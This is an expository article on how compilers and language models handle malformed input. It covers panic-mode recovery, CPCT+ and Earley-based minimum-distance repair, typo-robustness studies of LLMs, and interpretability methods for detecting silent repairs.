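# How language models handle malformed input internally, and why it matters for oversight

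## Grammars, broken strings and the parts of a transformer

Large language models accept almost any string of text as input. A compiler rejects source code with a missing bracket, but a language model usually processes text with missing brackets, misspelled words or incomplete sentences, and often gives the answer the user wanted. Researchers only partly understand how models do this. That gap matters for oversight because a model that corrects its instructions without any visible sign may follow instructions that no one gave.

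*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) describes a typical case. People type Japanese by sound and then pick the written form from a menu, so a common mistake is to pick a different word with the same pronunciation. One test question asked which Nintendo console, as of 2024, has a controller with eight buttons. In the damaged version, the characters for "original sin" replaced those for "currently", because both words are pronounced *genzai*. The model still chose the right console, and its output did not mention original sin.

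The model's silence proves little, since the prompt allowed only a single letter as output. The correct answer is also hard to interpret. The model may have restored "currently" from the sound or the context, or it may have ignored the odd word because the year and the rest of the question were enough. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the surrounding context kept many such questions answerable, which is compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires looking at the computation inside the model.

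This tolerance has limits. Across the eleven models in the same study, average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions and 60.5% with homophone errors, but 54.2% when a wrong keystroke had turned words into nonsense. (The homophone errors could affect only words in a fixed list of word sets.) *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* reports that many models keep notable performance even when nearly every word has its letters shuffled. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos lowered scores in every model family and hurt multi-step reasoning more than classification. On one set of mathematics problems, the Qwen models' scores fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest typo rate.

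Compiler writers faced the same problem decades earlier and developed exact procedures for it. Some procedures discard input until parsing can restart (panic mode), and others look for the nearest valid string (minimum-distance repair). Because they are exact, these procedures can serve as hypotheses about what a language model does, provided one can work out what each would do to a given string, which a small artificial language makes possible.

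### A grammar and a string that breaks it

A *terminal* is a symbol that can appear in the finished text, such as a bracket or a semicolon. A *nonterminal* is a name for a kind of phrase and never appears in the finished text. A *context-free grammar* is a finite set of rules, each of which lets one nonterminal turn into a sequence of symbols regardless of what stands around it. One nonterminal is the start symbol, and the language consists of every string of terminals that the rules can produce from it. Aho and Johnson (1974), in *LR Parsing*, introduce these ideas with a grammar for lists separated by commas. The grammar below is a close relative, with semicolons for commas and two kinds of bracket added:

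```
List → List ; Item | Item
Item → ( Item ) | [ Item ] | x
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and List is the start symbol. In words, a list is one or more items with semicolons between them, and an item is an `x` inside any number of properly nested brackets, or none. The string `( [ x ] ) ; x` belongs to the language. Its *parse tree* records which rule produced which stretch:

```
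List
├─ List
│  └─ Item
│     ├─ (
│     ├─ Item
│     │  ├─ [
│     │  ├─ Item ── x
│     │  └─ ]
│     └─ )
├─ ;
└─ Item ── x
```

A *parser* is a program that tries to build such a tree for a string. If no tree exists, the string is malformed.

Now take out the closing square bracket. The result, `( [ x ) ; x`, is the damaged string that the following sections use throughout. A parser that reads it from left to right faces these options:

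| Read so far | What can legally come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `(` or `[` or `x` |
| `(` | `(` or `[` or `x` |
| `( [` | `(` or `[` or `x` |
| `( [ x` | only `]` |

The next symbol is `)`, so the parser detects an error at the fourth symbol. It could not have done so sooner, because `( [ x` is the beginning of infinitely many valid strings. Grune and Jacobs (2008), in the textbook chapter *Error Handling*, call this the correct-prefix property. A parser with this property stops at the first symbol after which the text so far cannot begin any valid string. Some parsers lack it. Those that analyse the whole string at once may find only that no parse tree exists, without locating the error.

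Even a parser with the correct-prefix property may detect an error later in the string than where the writer made it. Two different one-symbol edits would make the damaged string valid. Inserting `]` before `)` gives `( [ x ] ) ; x`, which implies that the writer left out a symbol just before the point of detection. Deleting `[` gives `( x ) ; x`, which implies that the mistake was two symbols earlier, at a place the parser had already accepted. The grammar provides no basis for choosing between these explanations.

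In real code the gap can be much wider. *An LR(k) Error Diagnosis and Recovery Method* (Charles, 1991) gives a line of Pascal that declares a `FUNCTION` but never states its return type. Changing the first word to `PROCEDURE` would make the line valid. The parser doesn't detect the error until the semicolon, 15 tokens later.

English and Japanese have no complete written grammar of this kind, so prose can be more or less malformed, while a string in code or an artificial language either is malformed or isn't. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical, although most readers stumble over it. The "original sin" question contains only real words, but one of them is absurd in context. Mibayashi and Ohshima also tested wide versions of Latin letters and digits, a typographic change that left average accuracy unchanged. Experimenters usually avoid this vagueness by damaging clean text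 themselves, so that "malformed" means "different from a known original". This definition is workable, but it treats the original as the right answer even where another reading of the damaged text would be reasonable.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. The model's software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelling of it may be split into several. Tokens therefore may not match a grammar's terminals. For example, a vocabulary built from ordinary code might well contain `);` as one token. For the damaged string, we assume one token per symbol, which researchers can arrange when they train a model on an artificial language.

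Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer *ℓ* updates the hidden state *h* at position *i* by addition:

*h*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *h*(*i*, *ℓ* − 1) + attention(*i*, *ℓ*) + feedforward(*i*, *ℓ*)

*Attention* brings in information from other positions. For each position, the layer computes weights based on how well that position's vector matches the vectors at other positions. The weights sum to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted sum of the content at those positions. Several of these operations, called attention heads, run in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for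 Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons and heads that repair typos.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a model could in principle hold both a corrected reading of a word and a trace of the misspelling at the same position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

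Transformers that generate text also use *causal masking*, which lets attention at a position draw only on that position and earlier ones. The damaged string `( [ x ) ; x` and the intact string `( [ x ] ) ; x` share their first three tokens, so the hidden states at those positions are identical in both runs, at every layer. The first hidden state that can carry any sign of damage is the one at `)`, which is also where the parser stops. A parser with the correct-prefix property must detect the error there, but a transformer may register it there, several tokens later or not at all. The model also cannot go back and change the hidden state at `[`. If it comes to treat that bracket as a stray, only the hidden states from `)` onwards can reflect the change.

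Four tools recur in the experiments. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property such as "this string is broken" from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. If `)` appears at the fourth position only in the broken examples, the probe can succeed just by recognising the bracket, so researchers need to choose the comparison strings carefully.

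*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. This is simplest when both inputs have the same number of tokens, so a substituted token is easier to study than a missing one. *Ablation* sets a component's output to zero or to an average value and measures what the model can no longer do. A component may serve several purposes, so a drop in performance does not show that it specifically handles typos.

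*ROC-AUC* measures a detector by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malformed input higher than a randomly chosen well-formed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The number of false alarms also depends on the score threshold and on how rare malformed inputs are.

### Detecting, recovering, repairing and reporting

In everyday use, a model "handling" a typo can mean detection, recovery, repair or correction, which writers on compilers distinguish. Grune and Jacobs separate detection, recovery and correction, and note that some authors prefer to call the last "repair" because the altered input may not be what the user meant. Dain (1989), in *Automatic Error Recovery for LR Parsers in Theory and Practice*, reserves "correction" for changes that produce what the user meant. Dain points out that no method can guarantee this without asking the user.

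*Detection* means establishing that the string is outside the language in the case of a parser, and having hidden states that differ in some usable way when the input is malformed in the case of a transformer. *Recovery* means continuing after the error. A parser could skip from the bad bracket to the semicolon and read the final `x` correctly without determining what the first item was. *Repair* goes further than recovery and treats the damaged string as one particular valid string, such as `( [ x ] ) ; x`. *Reporting* means telling the user about the error.

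In a compiler these steps normally happen together because the programmer who wrote the parser made detection trigger a message, but nothing links them in a language model. A misspelled word might end up with nearly the same hidden state as the correct word, which would be a repair with no separate detection step. A model might also detect a missing bracket and then fail to handle it sensibly. A *silent repair* is one that isn't mentioned in either the output or the visible reasoning, and nobody can tell whether one happened in the Nintendo question.

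Copying tasks reveal more because any repair shows up as a difference between the original and the copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) asked models that process images to transcribe pages containing scrambled words, then added an instruction to copy everything exactly and fix nothing. For one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction cut the extra word errors due to scrambling by about half, from 2.04% to 1.07%, but its baseline error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

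How much a repair matters depends on what it adds. *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers* (Diekmann and Tratt, 2018) describes a calculator built on a parser that repairs its input. Given `(2 + 3`, the parser inserts the closing bracket and the calculator returns 5, a result few people would dispute. Given `(2 + )`, the smallest repair inserts a number, but nothing in the input shows which number the user meant. Diekmann and Tratt therefore mark every token as typed or inserted, so that later code can avoid calculating with an inserted number. A transformer has no such marks built in. If its hidden states distinguish restored words from typed ones, it learned the distinction in training, and only experiments can find it.

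## Panic mode and other repairs made where the error is noticed

A compiler that stops at the first syntax error reports only one mistake per run. In *Towards Automatic Error Recovery in Parsing Expression Grammars* (2018), de Medeiros and Mascarenhas give a short Java program that lacks a closing bracket on line 5 and a semicolon on line 7. A parser that cannot recover reports only the missing bracket. Code editors have another reason to recover, because features such as code completion use a parse tree and a half-typed program has no valid one.

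Continuing after an error also causes problems, because the parser has to guess where it is in the program, and a wrong guess makes correct code look faulty. The Java declaration `int x y;` contains one mistake, perhaps a missing comma. Diekmann and Tratt show that the standard Java compiler inserts a semicolon before `y`. That leaves `y;` on its own, which is not valid Java either, so the compiler reports a second error, called a *cascading error*, that exists only because of the inserted semicolon. Good recovery finds the real later errors and adds few false ones.

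### Panic mode, step by step

The procedure is easiest to follow in a *shift-reduce parser*, which keeps a stack of what it has read. The parser *shifts* by moving the next input symbol onto the stack. It *reduces* by replacing the symbols on top of the stack with a nonterminal, once they match the right-hand side of a rule. On the intact string `( [ x ] ) ; x`, the parser shifts `(`, `[` and `x`, reduces `x` to Item, shifts `]`, reduces `[ Item ]` to Item, and continues until only List is left. Each stack entry also carries a *state*, which records the rules in progress and so determines which symbols can come next. The parser detects an error when the current state has no legal action for the next symbol.

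Panic mode gets past the error by throwing away material on both sides of it. GNU Bison, a program that builds parsers from grammars, provides a special terminal named `error` with which the grammar's author marks the places where parsing may restart. For the list grammar one extra rule will do, adapted from an example in Walker's lecture slides *Error Recovery*:

```
List → error ; Item
```

The semicolon is now the synchronizing token. In the four steps Walker describes, the parser pops the stack until it reaches a state where it can shift `error`, shifts `error`, discards input until the next symbol has a legal action, and resumes. On the damaged string, the steps go as follows.

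| What the parser does | Stack afterwards | Input left |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at `)` and reports an error | `( [ x` | `) ; x` |
| Pops `x`, `[` and `(`, since no rule allows `error` inside a bracket | empty | `) ; x` |
| Shifts `error` | `error` | `) ; x` |
| Discards `)` | `error` | `; x` |
| Shifts `;` and `x`, reduces `x` to Item | `error ; Item` | none |
| Reduces by the new rule | `List` | none |

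The parser has lost the whole first item but read the second correctly, so it has recovered without repairing the error. It also did not check the discarded symbols for further mistakes, which Wollowski (2018), in *Error Recovery*, considers acceptable where a single statement rarely contains several errors.

The result depends heavily on where the grammar's author allows a restart. Here are three possible rules, each added to the grammar on its own:

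| Restart rule | What the parser throws away | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| `List → error ; Item` | `( [ x )` | the second item |
| `Item → ( error )` | `[ x` | both items, the first with unknown contents |
| `Item → [ error ]` | `x`, then all remaining input | nothing, because no `]` ever arrives |

The Bison manual recommends rules like the last two, because a closing bracket whose partner the parser has already discarded would trigger another false error. The advice depends on the closing bracket being present. If it is missing and the grammar contains all three rules, the parser goes down the stack to the first suitable state, which is the one just after `[`, and loses the rest of the input, so the added restart point makes recovery worse.

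De Medeiros and Mascarenhas compute synchronizing tokens from the grammar, so parser authors do not have to pick them by hand. When a required symbol is missing, their parser skips ahead to anything that could legally follow that symbol. In the damaged string the missing symbol is `]`, and `)` can legally follow it. If the list rule is rewritten as a loop, as their type of parser requires, the parser would skip nothing and continue as if the `]` had been there, so panic mode with these tokens gives the same result as a repair.

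A synchronizing token can itself be the mistake. In `( [ x ; ] ) ; x`, the first semicolon is extra. With the first restart rule, the parser reports an error at that semicolon, restarts there, and immediately finds `]` where an item should begin. Bison limits such follow-on error messages by printing nothing about further errors until it has shifted three tokens in a row. This suppresses the false error here, but it would also suppress a real one, such as the missing second item in `( [ x ) ; )`.

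### Changing the input instead of skipping it

*Phrase-level recovery* makes a small edit where the parser detects the error. Wollowski's examples include replacing a comma with a semicolon and inserting a missing semicolon. The compiler's designer chooses the edits in advance and has to avoid any that would make the parser insert symbols forever. For the list grammar, a designer might have the parser insert `]` when it finds a `)` where only `]` is legal.

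*Error productions* are grammar rules that match common mistakes. With the extra rule `Item → [ Item`, the parser can recognise an unclosed square bracket, and the grammar's author can attach a precise message to it. The extra rule also makes the grammar ambiguous, because the string `[ [ x ]` now has two parse trees, one for each bracket that might be unclosed.

Both methods work badly when the mistake comes well before the parser detects it. Walker gives the line `type a := intArray[10] of 0`, where `type` should have been `var`. A parser that edits only where it stops will report an error at `:=` and change it to `=`, then report another at `[` and start deleting, so neither message points the programmer to `type`.

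Burke and Fisher's *A Practical Method for Syntactic Error Diagnosis and Recovery* (1982) describes a method that first tries to repair the error at the token where the parser stopped. It tries joining that token to a neighbour, inserting a token before it, replacing it, closing any open brackets or blocks, and deleting it. If none of these repairs works, the method moves back one stack symbol and tries again, going no further than the start of the enclosing block. It judges each repair by how far the parser then gets, looking up to 25 tokens ahead and requiring at least three. It discards longer stretches of text only if all of these attempts fail.

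Walker describes a simpler version that tries every single-token edit in a window of *k* tokens before the error. For a language with *N* types of token, the number of candidates is

*k* + (*k* + 1)*N* + *k*(*N* − 1)

for deletions, insertions and substitutions respectively. ML-Yacc, a parser generator that uses the method, sets *k* to 15, so a language with 50 token types yields 1,550 candidates per error. On the damaged string two of the candidates, inserting `]` and deleting `[`, allow the parser to reach the end of the input, and the test of how far it gets cannot separate them. Burke and Fisher's original procedure would insert `]`, but only because it tries edits at the point of detection before it backs up as far as `[`.

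### CPCT+: all the cheapest local repairs

Diekmann and Tratt's algorithm, CPCT+, searches more thoroughly from the error onwards but does not back up. A search state consists of the parser's stack, the remaining input and the edits made so far. From each state, the algorithm can insert a token, delete the next token, or shift the next token as typed. Insertions and deletions each count as one edit, and shifts count as none. The algorithm tries sequences with fewer edits first. A sequence succeeds when it ends in three shifts in a row or completes the parse.

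Inserting `]` into the damaged string lets the parser shift `)`, `;` and `x`, so the search succeeds with one edit. Deleting `)` is also one edit, but the parser then can't continue because `;` is illegal after `( [ x`. CPCT+ would therefore report a single repair. It can't find the equally small repair of deleting `[`, because `[` comes before the point where the search starts. Diekmann and Tratt call this the biggest limitation of such algorithms, and give the missing `}` in Java as a common and frustrating example.

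Earlier algorithms of this type stopped at the first cheapest repair they found. CPCT+ collects every repair of that cost. For `int x y;` it offers three: delete `y`, insert a comma, or insert an equals sign. It then tests how far each repair allows parsing to continue, up to 250 tokens, keeps those that get furthest, applies one of them and carries on. The test matters for code such as this:

```
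class C {
  T x = 2 +
  T y = 3;
}
```

Inserting a comma, a question mark or an opening bracket before `y` takes one edit, but only the comma leaves the rest of the file free of errors.

The search can take too much time and memory, especially when brackets are unbalanced. With a Java grammar, three unmatched brackets took about 0.3 seconds and four took 3 seconds, while six used up all 32 GiB of the test machine's memory. Diekmann and Tratt therefore limited the algorithm to half a second per file. They ran it on 200,000 Java files that real users, mostly students, had tried to compile, each with at least one syntax error.

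| | Panic mode | CPCT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Error locations reported | 981,628 | 435,812 |
| Share of tokens skipped | 3.72% | 0.31% |
| Files not fully repaired in time | 0% | 1.63% |
| Mean recovery time per file | 0.000002 s | 0.014 s |

Nobody knows how many real errors the files contain, so the first row can only be used to compare algorithms. Even that comparison needs care, because an algorithm that stops halfway through a file reports fewer errors. An older algorithm in the same study reported only 374,731 error locations, probably because it failed on 5.54% of the files. CPCT+ failed on far fewer, and Diekmann and Tratt doubt that its failures explain the gap to panic mode. They also ran a version of CPCT+ that chose the repairs that got the parser least far. It reported 574,979 locations, about 32% more than the normal version but still far fewer than panic mode.

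The panic mode in this comparison is also crude. It works for any grammar, without hand-picked synchronizing tokens. The parser searches down its stack for a state that can accept the next symbol, and if there is none, it skips that symbol and tries again. On the damaged string, it would find no state that accepts `)` and none that accepts `;`. It would accept the second `x`, but as the contents of the still-open square bracket, and then report another error at the end of the input. One missing bracket would produce two error messages and a misread second item, which the restart rule with the semicolon would have avoided. The study therefore shows that local repair that takes little computation beats automatic skipping by a wide margin, but it did not test a grammar with carefully chosen restart points.

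A low error count also does not mean that the repairs matched what programmers intended. There were too many files to check by hand.

### When is a restart point certainly right?

A parser can avoid false errors by repairing nothing. In *noncorrecting recovery*, a method due to Helmut Richter, the parser checks only whether the text after the error could belong to some valid program. *Top-down Non-Correcting Error Recovery in LLgen* notes that this can miss errors but never introduces spurious ones. In the damaged string, the remaining `) ; x` could end many valid strings, so the parser would report only one error. However, it could not determine what the `)` closes, and a compiler needs that kind of context to process the code further.

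In *Certified Panic Mode*, Nidhögg (2026) seeks a middle option, a restart point that is correct no matter what the damaged part should have been. The paper concerns *lexing*, the earlier stage at which a scanner splits characters into tokens, always taking the longest token it can. In lexing, panic mode means skipping characters until the scanner finds a token.

Checking that the remaining text splits cleanly into tokens is not enough to show that a restart point is safe, because the point may still fall inside a token. Nidhögg gives a small example in which the only tokens are `ab` and `b`, and the text after the damage is `b`. That text is a valid token by itself, but if the lost text was `a`, the original was the single token `ab`.

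A definition that covers every repair at once avoids this problem. Let *t* be the text that a repair leaves unchanged, and let a repair be any string *r* placed in front of *t*. A short stretch of *t*, called the evidence, identifies a position *p* in *t*. That position is a sound restart point if, for every *r* that allows the scanner to get through the evidence, a token begins at position |*r*| + *p* of the combined text *rt*, where |*r*| is the length of *r*. The evidence may be one character that always begins a token, as `a` does in the example above and `b` does not, or a sequence of two to four characters that determines where a token begins. An algorithm can find these characters and sequences in advance from the token rules alone.

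Nidhögg tested this by substituting, deleting or inserting 1, 4 or 16 bytes in C-like and JSON text, which broke the scan in 43,736 trials. In 38,141 of them, the evidence for the first restart point lay wholly beyond the damage, and every restart point fell on a token boundary of the original text, as the theorem requires. In the other 5,595, the damage had reached the evidence, and only 1,589 restart points (28%) were correct. The least reliable were those that rested on a single character the damage had reached. In one C-like grammar, all 2,213 of these were wrong. Nidhögg suggests this is because random damage can easily produce one convincing character, but much less easily a convincing sequence.

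The proof therefore holds only if the evidence is genuine, which the scanner cannot check. When Nidhögg supplied the position where the damage ended, all 43,736 first restart points were correct. Without that position, the certified method was right 90.8% of the time, while a careful version of the older method of skipping to the next line was right 97.1% of the time. A cruder version, which restarts just after the newline character, was right once in 7,555 attempts on a real JSON file, because the scanner treats a newline and the indentation after it as one token.

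The same question has a clear answer for the list grammar, although Nidhögg's theorems do not cover parsers. No rule puts a semicolon inside brackets, so in a valid string every semicolon is followed by a new top-level item. Whatever the writer meant by `( [ x )`, restarting after the semicolon is right if the semicolon is genuine. In `( [ x ; ] ) ; x` the first semicolon is not genuine, so restarting there fails. If the grammar allowed lists inside brackets, even a genuine semicolon would not determine which list the next item belonged to.

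### The message

These methods discard and add different things, but all report the error. A parser built by Bison calls its error-reporting function before it pops anything from the stack, according to East Carolina University's *Panic-Mode Error Recovery*. Burke and Fisher's method generates the error message from the repair, so the programmer can see what the parser changed. CPCT+ lists all the repairs it ranks equally. This is usually helpful, but for the faulty Java expression `x = f(""a""b);` it found 23,067 of them.

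The three-token rule lets some later errors go unreported. The Yacc documentation hosted by TU Dortmund describes an interactive program that asks the user to retype a faulty line. If the new line has a mistake in its first two tokens, the parser deletes the faulty tokens without reporting an error, which the documentation calls "clearly unacceptable". Yacc therefore provides a command that turns messages back on. Even without that command, the user has already seen one error message.

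Compilers can also withhold the program. The group behind Diekmann and Tratt's parser, softdevteam, suggests that a compiler might still check types after a syntax error but not generate code, since users could otherwise believe that the code was safe to run. A wrong guess therefore usually means some confusing messages and another attempt at compiling, although some older compilers did run the programs they had repaired.

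## Minimum-distance repair and Earley-based correction

A global method searches for the valid string closest to the whole input and can make edits anywhere in it, whereas CPCT+ changes nothing before the point where the error is detected.

The *edit distance* *d*(*s*, *t*) between two strings is the fewest single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn *s* into *t*. The distance from a string to a language *L* is the smallest edit distance to any string in that language:

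*d*(*s*, *L*) = min { *d*(*s*, *t*) : *t* in *L* }

A valid string has distance 0. *Minimum-distance repair* replaces a malformed string with a member of the language at the smallest possible distance.

Inserting `]` or deleting `[` makes the damaged string `( [ x ) ; x` valid, so its distance from the language is 1. No other single edit works. Each item in the list grammar consists of one `x` and some number of bracket pairs, so its length is odd, and every further item also adds a semicolon. All valid strings therefore have an odd number of symbols. The damaged string has six, and a substitution would not change that. An insertion must close the `[`, and `]` fits only between `x` and `)`. A deletion must remove the unmatched `[`.

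In 1972 Alfred Aho and Thomas Peterson showed that a parser can find the valid string nearest to its input by counting errors as it reads. They modified an algorithm that Jay Earley had published two years before. Comparing the input with every valid string would be impossible, because there are infinitely many.

### Earley's algorithm

A shift-reduce parser follows a single analysis. The algorithm that Earley (1970), in *An Efficient Context-Free Parsing Algorithm*, describes works for any context-free grammar, because it carries along every analysis that is still possible. After each symbol it builds a list of *items*. An item has the form [A → α·β, i], where A → αβ is a grammar rule, the dot separates the part already matched from the part still to come, and i is the number of symbols that came before this phrase. For example, `[Item → ( · Item ), 0]` describes a bracketed item that began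 at the very start of the text. The parser has read its `(` and now expects an Item. (Earley's version can also store a few symbols of lookahead, which the example does not need.)

Three steps fill the lists:

- *Predict.* If the dot stands before a nonterminal, add every rule for that nonterminal, with the dot at the beginning and the current position as i.
- *Scan.* If the dot stands before a terminal and the next input symbol is that terminal, copy the item into the next list with the dot moved past it.
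- *Complete.* If the dot has reached the end of a rule for A, a phrase of type A is finished. Go back to the list where it began, find the items that were waiting for an A, and add them to the current list with the dot moved past it.

The text is valid if the last list contains a finished List that began at position 0. On the damaged string, the items that matter are these:

| Read so far | Items | Steps |
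|---|---|---|
| `(` | `[Item → ( · Item ), 0]` and `[Item → · [ Item ], 1]` | scan, predict |
| `( [` | `[Item → [ · Item ], 1]` and `[Item → · x, 2]` | scan, predict |
| `( [ x` | `[Item → x ·, 2]` and `[Item → [ Item · ], 1]` | scan, complete |
| `( [ x )` | none | nothing to scan |

After `( [ x`, the only unfinished item in the list needs `]`. The next input symbol is `)`, so the new list stays empty and the parser reports an error. The earlier list for `(` has an unfinished item that still needs an Item inside the round brackets. Both repairs complete that Item.

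### Adding the errors to the grammar

Aho and Peterson added enough error productions to the grammar for it to generate any string at all. The parser's task is then to find the derivation that uses the fewest of those rules. Sakkas, Endres and colleagues (2022), in *Seq2Parse*, set the rules out in full. For every terminal *t* there is a new nonterminal, E_t, which covers both a correct *t* and everything that might go wrong where a *t* belongs:

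```
E_t → t            the token is correct           cost 0
E_t → (nothing)    the token is missing           cost 1
E_t → Replace      another token is in its place  cost 1
E_t → Insert t     junk comes before the token    cost 1 per junk token
```

Each grammar rule that contains terminals gets a copy with E_t in place of *t*, and one more rule allows junk at the end of the text. By Sakkas and colleagues' counting method, the list grammar's five rules need 38 more.

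Each item now carries an error count *k*, so [A → α·β, i, k] means that the parser has matched α with *k* errors. When the parser completes a phrase, it adds the phrase's errors to those of the item that needs that phrase next. If two items differ only in *k*, the parser can drop the one with more errors, since it can't lead to a nearer string. Rajasekaran and Nicolae (2014) explain in *An error correcting parser for context free grammars that takes less than cubic time* that the value of *k* for the finished start symbol in the last list is the edit distance from the input to the language.

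The table follows both repairs of the damaged string. To keep the items readable, it writes each terminal where the full version has E_t.

| Read so far | `]` is missing | `[` is junk |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `[Item → ( · Item ), 0, 0]` | the same item |
| `( [` | `[Item → [ · Item ], 1, 0]` | `[Item → · x, 1, 1]` |
| `( [ x` | `[Item → [ Item ] ·, 1, 1]` | `[Item → x ·, 1, 1]` |
| `( [ x`, after completing | `[Item → ( Item · ), 0, 1]` | the same item |
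| `( [ x )` | `[Item → ( Item ) ·, 0, 1]` | the same item |
| all six symbols | `[List → List ; Item ·, 0, 1]` | the same item |

After the third symbol, the parser has two explanations for `[ x`. It could be `[ x ]` without its closing bracket, or an `x` with a stray `[` in front. Either one gives a finished Item with one error, and both then lead to the same item, which expects `)`. A single chain of items covers both repairs from then on. To list both, the parser has to store how each item arose and trace the two histories back. If it stores only one history per item, it will output one repair without showing that the other was equally good.

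The parser also sets up both explanations before it reaches `)`, while the text is still the beginning of a valid string. If the next symbol had been `]`, the parser would have chosen the error-free analysis. When it reads `)` instead, it also tries treating that symbol as a substitute for `]`. This leaves the opening `(` without a partner, so the analysis reaches `[Item → ( Item ) ·, 0, 2]`, and the parser can drop it in favour of the same item with a count of 1.

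### Why the nearest string may not be the intended one

Counting errors does not settle which of the two repairs is right, and the writer may have meant neither. This text could also come from someone who was changing `( x )` to `[ x ]` and had typed the new opening bracket but not yet removed the old parentheses. They wanted `[ x ] ; x`, which is two edits away, so a minimum-distance method would never suggest it.

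Ties are common in practice. Bavishi, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Repair for Low-Code Formula Languages*, give an example adapted from a real user's formula in PowerFx, the language of Microsoft's Power Apps:

```
If(!IsBlank(LunchSeminar, UpdateContext(LunchSeminarVar : LunchSeminar)))
```

The correct version closes the first bracket after `LunchSeminar` and puts curly braces around the pair with the colon, which takes three edits. Another three-edit repair changes the colon to a dot and turns the second `LunchSeminar` into a function call. LaMirage, the system Bavishi and colleagues built, ranks candidates by distance and breaks ties with a language model trained on well-formed formulas. Its top suggestion was right for 174 of 200 faulty Excel formulas and 170 of 200 faulty PowerFx formulas. These formulas were already almost correct, and most needed only punctuation.

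Python programs are harder to repair this way. In *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, Considine (2025) compared broken Stack Overflow snippets of fewer than 80 tokens with human fixes of at most three edits. About 54% of the fixes used the fewest edits possible, 35% used one more, and 11% used two more. Even a minimum-distance method that broke every tie correctly would have missed almost half of them.

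The share would probably be lower without the limit of three edits. In the 1.1 million Python programs that Sakkas and colleagues collected, mostly from beginners, the median fix changed four tokens, and 46.6% changed more. Some of those changes were cleanup unrelated to the syntax error, so the figures overstate the size of the necessary repairs.

### Why compilers kept to local repair

Earley's algorithm takes time proportional to *n*³ in the worst case, where *n* is the length of the text. The number of items in the list after *i* symbols can grow in proportion to *i*, because only an item's starting position can take more values as the text grows. Completing one item can require searching a whole earlier list, so each list may take around *i*² steps, and adding up all the lists gives *n*³. Earley proved that unambiguous grammars need at most time proportional to *n*². For many grammars,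 apparently including those of most programming languages, the time grows only linearly.

Error correction loses these savings because once any token might be correct, a substitute or junk, every string has many derivations and the grammar is no longer unambiguous. *The Dyck Language Edit Distance Problem in Near-linear Time* (Saha, 2014) gives the running time of Aho and Peterson's algorithm as O(|*G*|²*n*³), where |*G*| is the size of the grammar and *n* is the length of the input. Doubling the length of a file can thus multiply the time by eight, and doubling the size of the grammar can multiply it by four. Gene Myers's later algorithm reduced the grammar factor to |*G*|.

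Real grammars make that factor large. The Python grammar that Sakkas and colleagues used has 283 rules and 91 terminals, and the error rules add 641 more. In their test, the full error-correcting parser took 2 minutes and 55 seconds on a six-line program whose last line was `return b +`. The parser inserted a number after the plus sign, whereas the user had fixed the line by deleting the plus sign. Both repairs take one edit, but the parser's repair adds a value that the user never typed, the same problem as with `(2 + )` in Diekmann and Tratt's calculator.

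Dain, in *A Practical Minimum Distance Method for Syntax Error Handling*, rejects global correction as impractical because of its *n*³ time and *n*² memory, and proposes a local substitute. When the parser stops, the method generates short sequences of tokens that could legally come next, and measures the edit distance from each to the beginning of the remaining input. The closest sequence replaces the part of the input it matched. In Dain's example, the parser stops at the second `id` inside the brackets of

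```
id * ( id id id ) + id + id
```

With three-token sequences, `+ id )` is one edit away from the upcoming `id id )`, so the parser replaces the upcoming tokens with it and continues with `id * ( id + id ) + id + id`. The running time grows linearly with input length. Judged against global minimum-distance correction, the method performed as well as is theoretically possible on 80% of a standard collection of faulty Pascal programs. Like CPCT+, it would insert `]` into the damaged list string but could not delete `[`.

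Even a faster algorithm would have to guess what an ill-formed program was supposed to mean. Bavishi and colleagues contrast this with compilers, which have to be deterministic and preserve a program's meaning.

### Faster algorithms

Lyon's *Syntax-directed least-errors analysis for context-free languages* (1974) was an early attempt to make global correction easier to use. It combines Earley's algorithm with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its smaller parts once and storing the answers. The program accepts any finite string and returns the smallest number of errors that would explain it under the given grammar. Lyon emphasized details that help a programmer implement the method.

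Rajasekaran and Nicolae lowered the cubic bound itself, treating the size of the grammar as fixed. They showed that the problem reduces to a variant of matrix multiplication, the *tropical product*, which replaces multiplication with addition and addition with taking the minimum:

*Z*(*i*, *j*) = min over *k* of [ *X*(*i*, *k*) + *Y*(*k*, *j*) ]

Suppose *X*(*i*, *k*) is the fewest edits that turn the text between positions *i* and *k* into a phrase of type B, and *Y*(*k*, *j*) is the same for a phrase of type C between *k* and *j*. Their tropical product, *Z*(*i*, *j*), is the fewest edits that produce a B followed by a C, over every possible split point *k*. With one fast algorithm for this product, the total time was O(*n*³ (log log *n*)³ / (log *n*)²), slightly better than a bound that had stood since 1972. If only repairs of up to *M* edits matter, the work is comparable to *M* + 1 ordinary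 matrix multiplications.

Accepting a near-minimum repair can save much more time. Saha studied text that consists only of brackets of several kinds. The simplest of Saha's algorithms puts opening brackets on a stack. When a closing bracket doesn't match the one on top, the algorithm deletes one of the two at random. Without its other symbols, the damaged string is `( [ )`. The algorithm compares `)` with `[`. Half the time it deletes `[`, and the round brackets then match after one edit. The other half of the time it deletes `)` and then the two unmatched opening brackets, which makes three edits.

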